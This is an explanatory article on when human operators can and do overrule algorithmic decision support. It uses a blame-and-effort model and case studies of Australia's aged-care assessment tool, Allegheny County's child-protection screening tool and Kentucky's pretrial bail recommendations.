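# When operators may overrule an algorithm: override rights and organisational context in human–AI teams

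## What a right to override is, and what makes it usable

Decision support is software that informs a decision a person formally makes. Judges see risk scores before they set bail, doctors see suggested treatments, and officials who handle benefits, child protection or immigration see lists of people ranked or sorted by a program. The operator is the person who receives that output and decides what to do with it. An override is the operator's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation, and an override right is permission to do so in stated circumstances. An employer, a profession or a law may grant that permission.

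The usual argument for a right to override is that the human and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. In a bail hearing, the example McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) give in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants, while the judge hears this defendant answer questions in court. Critics find it ironic that organisations often install these systems because they expect better decisions than their experts make, and then appoint the same experts to correct them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge this irony in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

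Operators may never use a clear right to override an algorithm, or may find ways around its output without having that right. The override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that operators reject, is therefore hard to interpret when it is low. The algorithm may be good, the operators may have stopped checking it, or they may check, disagree and go along anyway because disagreeing is too burdensome.

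### Four things an operator needs

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight of a system. The overseer needs causal power (an available action that changes the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). These conditions describe the overseer. For comparing workplaces, it is more useful to look at four things that others must supply: permission, the technical means, enough time and information, and institutional backing. Backing is the organisation's support for a person who uses the override right properly, even when the result is bad. Lacking any one of the four can prevent an operator from using the right.

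Australia's home-care assessors lack permission to override the algorithm that sets an older person's funding. A trained assessor gathers detailed information about the person's health, mobility and circumstances and enters it into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm assigns a level of government funding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) lists that classification as an automated decision. According to Liao, a writer for an Australian aged-care guide, early official guidance promised assessors an override function, but it was removed before the tool went live in November 2025. Its absence was therefore a policy choice rather than an engineering problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably.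 EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's concern that assessors cannot change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

The department has since moved to let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, a change that people in the sector call a "workaround", according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This is not an override, because assessors can correct the inputs but must still accept the algorithm's result. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong now has a motive to skew the answers. In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, despite the governing party's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised some other form of human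 oversight instead. In late November a Senate committee was still asking for legislation, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

The technical means can also fail on their own. A worker who oversees a factory robot may be fully entitled to stop it, see that it is about to hurt someone, have the employer's support, and press a stop button that does not work. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give the person influence. Real accidents seldom involve only one failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, both the means and the information failed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how an automatic system on the aircraft sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots hesitated or struggled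 to override it, partly because they had little training on it and little information about it.

Doctors who used Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, could prescribe a different treatment, and IBM relied on them to catch the system's errors. But according to the EDPS, many had neither the time nor enough understanding of how the system worked to challenge it with confidence.

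Backing is the hardest of the four to judge from a written rule. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers were formally allowed to change the category. According to the EDPS briefing, local managers in some offices discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Those advisers were also overworked and poorly trained, so backing was not all they lacked. The same briefing's account of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, is a clearer case of missing backing. Staff could in theory override the automated debt notices and understood enough to do so, but management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in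 *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about arrangements like these, which give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it.

Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from a real option that is merely unattractive, a useful distinction for thinking about missing backing. An adviser whose manager frowns on overrides can still override, but the manager raises the override cost, which is the time, paperwork, need for a supervisor's approval or blame that an override brings to the person who makes it.

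### Forms of override rule

The written rule partly determines how hard it is to override an algorithm. Under the most permissive rules, the output is advice and the operator chooses freely. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one version, staff may object to the AI's proposals, and nothing takes effect until a manager accepts it. In the other, the proposals are defaults, which take effect unless someone changes them, and an employee must justify any departure. The software is identical in both versions, but it has far more influence over the work in the second.

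A rule at Britain's Home Office also makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The department's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom-of-information requests, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection. The Home Office replies that staff may accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either, according to a decision on the case by the ICO, the UK's information regulator. Both accounts can be true, since officials may be free to reject a recommendation but discouraged by the extra work of explaining why. Privacy International gives no figures on how often officials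 reject recommendations, so we can only guess how strongly the rule influences them.

Having to give reasons for an override can both help and deter operators. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must account for their decisions to pay closer attention and inform themselves better. They also expect some operators to let a bad output stand because they would have to report the override and doubt they could explain it well. An operator may correctly sense that something is wrong but find it hard to explain in writing.

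A stricter default requires a supervisor's approval for overrides. The supervisor can catch a bad override, and the EDPS recommends a "four-eyes" check of this general kind for critical decisions. But if only overrides go to the supervisor, the check can't catch cases where the operator wrongly accepts the algorithm's output. The operator also has to disagree with the algorithm in front of the person who may write their appraisal.

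A one-way override lets the operator change the algorithm's output in only one direction, for example to raise a risk level but not lower it. A raise-only override makes sense where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. The drawback is that operators can correct ratings that are too low but not ones that are too high, and the final ratings are never lower than the algorithm's.

Some employers could instead ration overrides, giving each operator a fixed number to use. Operators then have to save them for the cases where they disagree most strongly with the algorithm. Even if nobody asks for reasons or blames the operator, an override used today leaves one fewer for next week. The number allowed also need not match how often the algorithm is wrong.

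At the strict end, operators must follow the recommendation unless a stated condition holds, such as that following it would be dangerous. Any later dispute is about whether that condition held, not whether the operator's overall judgement was better. Such rules suit situations with no time to deliberate.

### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance is whether and how people use a system's output. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish it from trust, because an employee may have to follow recommendations they distrust, or may trust a system in general but reject a particular recommendation. They distinguish both from authority, by which they mean the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to the output.

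Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues, quoting earlier research, say that people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Good systems make this worse, because it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when a tool is nearly always right. A long run without bad consequences can turn that into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Experience does not reliably protect people from this bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

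The opposite error is to reject good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when it is unwarranted, and it can come from too little trust in the system or too much confidence in one's own ability. Both errors are common enough that adding a person to an algorithm does not reliably help. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which found that humans and AI together did better on average than humans alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. A higher override rate is therefore an improvement only if operators are rejecting the bad recommendations and keeping the good ones.

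Some operators notice that a recommendation is bad but follow it for cover, the protection from blame that comes from doing what the algorithm recommended. Bail recommendations in Kentucky can give judges this protection. In the records, these operators look the same as those with automation bias, who miss the error. Better training and clearer screens might help someone who missed the error, but not someone who spotted it and expected trouble for saying so.

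### When overriding pays: an illustration

Simple algebra shows how blame and effort affect an operator whose perception is perfectly sound. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose there are two possible actions, the algorithm recommends one, and exactly one is right. Let *q* be the operator's probability that the recommendation is wrong and *L* the loss from a wrong decision, as the operator feels it. *Bo* is the blame for a wrong override, *Bf* the blame for wrongly following, and *c* the effort of overriding. An operator who follows is wrong with probability *q* and then bears *L* + *Bf*. An operator who overrides pays *c* for certain and is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, at a cost of *L* + *Bo*. Overriding pays when

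c + (1 − q)(L + Bo) < q(L + Bf),

which rearranges to

q > (L + Bo + c) / (2L + Bo + Bf).

| Situation | L | Bo | Bf | c | Overriding pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame, no effort | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blame for wrong overrides | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Blame for wrong overrides, plus effort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Blame for wrongly following | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |

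With no blame and no effort, the operator does whatever is more likely to be right. If wrong overrides bring blame and overriding requires some paperwork, an operator who is 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it. If the organisation punishes only wrongful following, the operator starts to reject recommendations that are probably right. The imbalance in blame causes this. When *Bo* and *Bf* are both 10 and there is no effort, the threshold returns to 0.50.

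Effort can also prevent overrides entirely. Whenever *c* is larger than *L* + *Bf*, the threshold is above 1 and overriding is never worthwhile, even for an operator who is certain. *L* includes only the part of the loss that the operator feels. When the harm falls on a stranger and nobody blames staff for following the software, *L* + *Bf* may be so small that a tedious form is enough to stop operators from overriding.

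McLaughlin and Spiess develop a fuller version of this model. Their decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss for errors made against the recommendation. They attribute this loss to audits and backlash, or alternatively to the tendency to feel losses more than gains. The decision-maker therefore follows recommendations too often and makes too little use of what they privately know. McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing the algorithm to make less frequent use of the recommendation that is personally risky to reject, and to give no recommendation in some uncertain cases.

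Their model also allows one kind of error to be worse than the other, which the illustration leaves out. If wrongly releasing a defendant carries a loss of 30 and wrongly jailing one a loss of 10, a judge whom the algorithm advises to jail should release only if *q* is above 0.75, even with blame and effort left out of the calculation. A high threshold is therefore not proof that anything has gone wrong.

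The illustration also takes *q* as given. In practice the operator has to work it out, and automation bias acts at this step by leaving *q* too low. The illustration assumes two actions, though many decisions offer more. The formula also counts blame for every mistake, but blame depends on whether anyone finds out. A person held in jail on the algorithm's advice gets no chance to show that release would have been safe, so the operator may never be blamed for wrongly following that advice.

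## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may override the algorithm that helps them decide which reports about children to investigate. The county, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, introduced the algorithm, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. When the tool rates the risk as very high, the default is to investigate. In the tool's first two years, staff overrode that default about four times in ten.

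### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate hotline reports that allege abuse, whatever the tool's score. The county can choose whether to investigate most other reports, which concern things like neglect or parents' drug use. These made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

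A call screener takes down the details and looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which holds records from child welfare, the jail and other services. The screener then runs the tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the household and displays only the highest. The screener weighs that score against what the caller said and recommends for or against an investigation, and a supervisor makes the decision. If the county investigates, the investigator never sees the score. Researchers have therefore been able to use the investigators' findings as a check on the screening decisions.

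The first version of the tool predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The county dropped the prediction of new reports in November 2018 because it was too weakly related to serious abuse and neglect. On its current page about the tool, the department describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from the home, which is a court's response to harm.

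Most scores come with no recommendation. For the highest and lowest scores, a protocol sets a default decision, and since November 2018 the screener has seen the protocol's name instead of the score.

| In force from | Default is to investigate when | Default is not to investigate when |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | any child's placement score is 18 or higher | (no such protocol) |
| November 2018 | the score is 18 or higher and at least one child is under 16 | the score is 10 or lower and every child is 12 or older |
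| October 2019 | the score is 18 or higher and at least one child is under 16 | the score is 12 or lower and every child is 7 or older |

The conditions in the last row still applied in April 2024. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) puts a couple of these limits a point or a year higher or lower.

A supervisor who wants to drop a high-risk referral must override the default and justify this in writing, and the county reviews such overrides. Overriding to investigate a low-risk referral is easier because it needs no supervisor's approval, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. They also note that screeners do not normally learn what became of a family. Screeners may hear of a wrong decision not to investigate in the very rare cases where a child dies, but nobody tells them which investigations turned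 out to be pointless. Both the paperwork and the feedback therefore make it safer for staff to investigate.

### How often staff followed the default

From December 2016 to November 2018, staff nonetheless investigated only 61% of the referrals that the tool had marked for automatic investigation, an override rate of 39%, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). For a later period, the only evidence is a remark in the department's 2024 review of research on such tools that supervisors "regularly" override the defaults. Without a percentage, it is impossible to tell whether the age limits of 2018 reduced the override rate.

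Over the same two years, staff investigated 47% of the referrals with high scores but no automatic default, 42% of those with medium scores and 31% of those with low scores. Investigators then opened a case for 45% of the families that had come through the automatic default and for 35% of the low-scoring families they investigated. The second figure is high for families with low scores, but staff had picked these families out, presumably because the caller had described something worrying, and investigators who had not seen the score often agreed that the family needed help.

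The department was disappointed that the defaults, which it called "nudges" in its 2019 answers, had "led to only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and it considered a stronger approach. It explained that many of the flagged children were older and that the reasons for the call did not feel like abuse or neglect to the screeners. The tool scored these children highly because they had long histories with child protection and other services. The department defended the scores with hospital data showing that 0.65% of children with the highest score had gone to hospital for self-inflicted injury, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest.

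Both sides could be right. A 15-year-old may be in danger of self-harm without having neglectful parents, and it isn't obvious that investigating the parents would help. The department suggested steering such teenagers towards other services. Some of the 39% therefore reflects a disagreement about what an investigation is for, which a more accurate tool would not resolve.

Staff also bypassed the tool at first for some referrals, which the override rate does not show. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and receiving more calls than usual, they began sorting referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. Some referrals in the last group received high-risk scores when staff ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the department wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It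 then brought in extra support and began to monitor how long each referral took.

### The miscalculated scores

For the first two and a half years, many of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. When the tool looked up a family's records, some queries returned zero instead of the recorded number, so a parent with several earlier referrals might be counted as having none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. Screeners may have sensed a problem, since in a February 2017 survey by the county's consultants, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally met a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did.

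The accident gave the researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice when an algorithm is wrong, because no ethics board would allow an experiment that fed false risk scores to a child-abuse hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff had seen up to December 2017 with the scores that the tool should have produced. They excluded referrals with no score and those where staff had no choice, which left 11,802. They reasoned that staff who blindly followed the displayed scores would investigate the same share of referrals with similar scores, whether those scores were too low, too high or correct.

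Staff did not simply follow the score when it was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who did not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15% of the others. Staff had evidently learned something from the records or the call that the faulty score did not reflect.

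Staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the highest displayed scores, where an override might need a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals with the automatic flag and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they rejected wrong flags more often than flags in general, even with the extra step.

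Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data in a longer paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using regressions that controlled for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. The finding about low scores held up, but the finding about wrong flags became less reassuring. Wrongly flagged referrals seemed more likely to be investigated than similar referrals with no flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to any help for the family. The researchers see this as a hint of automation bias where overriding needs approval.

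These results are compatible, because staff can reject wrong flags more often than right ones and still be swayed by a wrong flag. But the evidence on this point is very thin. Only 41 referrals had a wrong flag, so the gap between 57% and 66% amounts to about four decisions, and the newer estimates did not reach the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Even a stronger result could not distinguish automation bias from override cost, since both produce the same recorded decisions.

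The nature of the fault probably explains better than the approval requirement why staff caught underestimated scores more reliably than overestimated ones. Most overestimated scores carried no flag, so staff could have ignored them without approval. The fault mostly hid information, such as past referrals, that a screener could find in the family's file, and a worrying record that is missing from a score is easier to notice than a score that is a few points too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it important that staff kept access to the original records and that many had learned to read them before the tool existed.

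Missing flags were far more common, and more informative. By Fogliato and colleagues' counts, 2,849 referrals should have had the automatic flag, but it did not appear on 1,958 of them. Staff investigated these at about the same rate as the referrals where it did appear, which fits the department's complaint that its nudges changed little. In the 2020 paper, the share of the riskiest referrals that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% after August 2016, but the flag can hardly explain most of that rise if the rate was about the same without it. Most of the referrals missing the flag still had fairly high scores, and staff may also have learned from the tool to look harder at a family's history.

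However, the fault did not affect referrals at random. Referrals with underestimated scores may have been riskier than even their corrected scores suggested, so staff may have been responding to danger that neither score captured. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although it is only a prediction. The best reply to both concerns, at least for underestimated scores, is that investigators often found families in need when they carried out the extra investigations.

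### Experienced and new screeners

If staff caught the errors because they had learned the job without the tool, new staff who had always worked with it should be worse at catching them. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for this difference by comparing senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with junior screeners, who had started afterwards and handled at least 300. For referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, senior screeners were far more likely to recommend an investigation. The decisions of less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely.

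Yet they found no evidence that experience affected how well people compensated for the miscalculated scores. This is mildly reassuring about new staff, since people can follow scores more closely in general without following the wrong ones. But the junior screeners worked alongside senior colleagues and under the same supervisors, and may have picked up their habits. Staff could behave differently in an office where nobody has worked without the tool.

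### What screeners knew and the pressure they felt

Before the launch, staff had a three-hour training session. In the consultants' survey of February 2017, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicts and how to use it. Kawakami and colleagues, however, observed and interviewed screeners for a 2022 study and, according to the department's 2024 review, found that they did not know which facts went into the score or how much each one counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes these efforts as a collaborative "game" that staff played to learn about the tool, which they considered unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly.

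The survey and the interviews are compatible, because a screener can know that the score predicts removal from the home without knowing why a particular family got a 19. Screeners need to know why to judge whether the score fails to account for something or reflects something they missed. Without that knowledge, according to the same interviews, screeners relied on the details of the allegation. They built a causal account of the family's situation and then decided whether the score fitted it.

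Some screeners also told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They felt that the county discounted their feedback about the tool. The department had foreseen the worry about pressure. In its 2019 document, it answered the question of whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score" by citing the supervisors' full discretion and the large share of flagged referrals that supervisors had declined to investigate.

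An override rate near 40% rules out a general fear of overriding. It is weaker evidence about cases where a screener has only mild doubts and the extra work may be enough to settle the matter, as in the threshold example above. Screeners were also right about their employer's preferences, since the same 2019 document treats the 61% agreement rate as too low and discusses how to raise it. Institutional backing in Allegheny was therefore mixed, because supervisors could and did override, while the leadership openly wanted more agreement. By 2024 the department had the better idea of telling screeners when their overrides tend to improve decisions and when they make them worse, which at least treats some overrides as good.

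### Why the findings on racial disparities differ

About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13% of its population is Black. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues argued that workers reduce the racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions. In a heading in its 2024 review, the department seemed to claim the opposite, that the tool itself was "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities".

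Cheng and colleagues compared what staff decided with what the tool would have decided alone. After their paper came out, the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

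Rittenhouse and colleagues object that a comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions made after August 2016 with earlier ones, when staff had no score. Their comparison is more useful to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, but the comparison with the tool alone is the relevant one for deciding whether staff should be able to override it.

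| Gap between Black and other children in the share investigated, in percentage points | Tool alone | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 17.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | not estimated | 10.9 | 8.9 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since some researchers count children and others count referrals, and they exclude different cases. Still, the first column shows that the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap than the staff did. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 15 points even when they held the number of investigations constant. The gap that Stapleton and colleagues found is therefore not just a result of investigating too many families, although their version of the tool selects everyone with a high score, or 58% of children. Fogliato and colleagues also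 found that staff did not follow the tool more readily for one race than for another, so the staff's smaller gap came from the other information they used, not from overriding the tool for Black families in particular.

Studies still disagree about whether the tool improved on the staff's earlier decisions. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, and the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues show hardly any. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell by 2.0 points, or about 19%. Their better-known figure, 46%, comes from comparing families with the same score and similar circumstances. Among the families with the highest scores, they estimated a reduction of 83%.

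Part of the difference comes from the periods the studies cover. Fogliato and colleagues' data end in December 2017 and Stapleton and colleagues' in mid-2018, so both cover only the first version of the tool, which had faulty scores and predicted new reports. The county dropped that prediction partly because it expected it to over-represent Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues follow referrals through 2020 and so include the later versions. They have to assume that nothing else changed the gap between Black and white families over the same years. They tested this assumption against earlier trends and saw no obvious violation, but such a test cannot rule out another change that happened when the tool was introduced.

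Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclose, but the county did not commission this analysis. It did commission an evaluation by Stanford researchers, whose results were in the same direction but less conclusive. They estimated that the gap had shrunk by 32% in investigations, 92% in case openings and 100% in removals. The department's 2023 summary of that evaluation marks only the case-opening result as statistically significant. The comparison table in the 2024 review repeats the three percentages without showing which was significant.

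The best evidence that a score can narrow the gap comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills randomised screening staff's access to a similar tool. Randomisation removes the worry that other changes caused the effect. According to the department's 2024 review, access to the score halved the racial gap in investigations there. Staff still made the decisions, so the experiment supports giving them a score but not automating the decision.

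None of these researchers can easily say how accurate the staff or the tool were. In the original data, the tool alone was right about 51.0% of children and the staff about 46.5%. In the corrected data, the staff did better, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was better. They also question scoring staff on the tool's own target, removal within two years, when staff may instead be trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

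A narrower gap is not necessarily better for families. In Allegheny, the gap narrowed partly because staff investigated more white families with high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether those investigations helped the children.

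## Bail judges and recommendations from risk scores

Allegheny County introduced its score and its default decisions at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changed what staff did. Kentucky introduced risk scores and recommendations separately. Its judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when the state legislature added a recommendation in June 2011 about whom to release without money bail. Judges could reject the recommendation with a few words over the phone, yet it changed many decisions.

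### What changed in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may leave jail before trial. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. Judges often require money, and a defendant who cannot pay waits in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

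Kentucky's judges usually decide bail by phone in a few minutes, as Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A pretrial officer, who is a court employee, interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has yet reviewed the charges.

From March 2011 to June 2013, the score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, facing a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and lacking a verified local address added two. Officers classed a total of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and told the judge only the risk level.

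House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, set release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", as the recommendation for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It included no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give the pretrial officer a reason, but "flight risk" was enough. Overriding was therefore much easier than dropping a high-risk referral in Allegheny.

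The legislators used an existing prediction to ask judges for far more leniency, and their choice of cut-off was political. They recommended lenient bail for scores below 14. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but before the reform judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislators would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

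### New information or protection from blame

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, treats the reform as a natural experiment, meaning a real-world change that happens to create comparable groups, and uses it to test two explanations for why recommendations change decisions. They may give judges new information about the defendant, or they may make mistakes less damaging for the judge.

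A simplified version of Albright's model shows why the two lead to different predictions. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant given lenient bail will miss court or be rearrested, and *M* the blame the judge expects if that happens. Let *d* be the probability that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money when

p × M > d × D.

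Blame for misconduct appears only on the left because, in the model, a judge who required money looks right if the defendant then misbehaves.

If the recommendation only informs judges, it can change only *p*, their estimate of the defendant's risk. But the judges already knew the risk level that determined the recommendation, so on this explanation their decisions should have stayed the same. If the recommendation instead protects judges from blame, it lowers *M* for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges should then grant more of these defendants lenient bail and treat high-risk defendants as before. Suppose *d* × *D* is 1 and *M* is 10, so that the judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the recommendation halves *M*, the threshold rises to 20%.

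Albright compared about 131,000 initial bail decisions from before and after the reform. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out of the comparison.

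The 30–40% estimate is for marginal cases, where the defendant's score was close to the cut-off between 13 and 14. After the reform, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Besides the recommendation, the judge also heard a different risk label for each group ("moderate" below the cut-off and "high" above it), and defendants just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But those two differences also existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives an estimate of 6.2 points for the recommendation's effect. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

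However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have received new information. Albright estimated how common this was by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

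Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even for defendants with no risk factors who faced misdemeanour charges. Judges hardly need a label to see that the risk in these cases is low.

The weakest part of the study is the "before" period, which lasts less than three months because officers used a slightly different checklist until March 2011. This makes the earlier gaps and the 80% figure imprecise. The check on obviously low-risk defendants does not depend on that figure, so it is more persuasive evidence that new information cannot explain the whole effect.

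### How strong the case for cover is

Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature if the released defendant commits a crime. In terms of the earlier illustration, the reform reduced the blame for wrongly following a recommendation and barely increased the effort of overriding one.

The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that after New York's bail reform, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail of a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

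The experiment rules out new information as the explanation more convincingly than it shows that judges feared blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because giving even a two-word reason was a nuisance. Either motive would also have made lenient bail more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and left it unchanged for high-risk ones. Protection from blame is a plausible explanation because Kentucky's judges face elections and the public sees only their lenient mistakes. To confirm it, researchers would need a case where judges' exposure to blame changed but the legislature's wishes did not.

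If the recommendations changed decisions by giving judges cover from blame, the decisions did not necessarily get worse. Judges who can be blamed for a release but not for a needless detention have a reason to be too strict, and cover for releases offsets it. Removing that cover may make decisions stricter. Albright cites a study by David Hausman of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after officials stopped receiving recommendations to release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of those recommendations alone.

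Most of Kentucky's judges also often did not follow the recommendations. Even after the rate of lenient bail rose 15 points from 31%, they still required money from roughly half of the defendants for whom the legislature recommended it. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. The rise was probably small partly because many defendants can pay their bail and would have been released anyway.

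### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

White defendants gained more from the reform than Black defendants. In an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the reform in June 2011, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, the rate of lenient bail in this group was 10 percentage points higher for white defendants, although the recommendation was the same for everyone.

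In Allegheny, the gap between Black and other children was smaller when staff made the decisions than it would have been under the tool alone. In Kentucky, judges' discretion widened the gap between Black and white defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

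One possible reason is that judges read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform before Albright did, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. Albright's figures suggest that differences between judges matter more. When Albright's analysis allowed for judges responding differently to the reform, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less.

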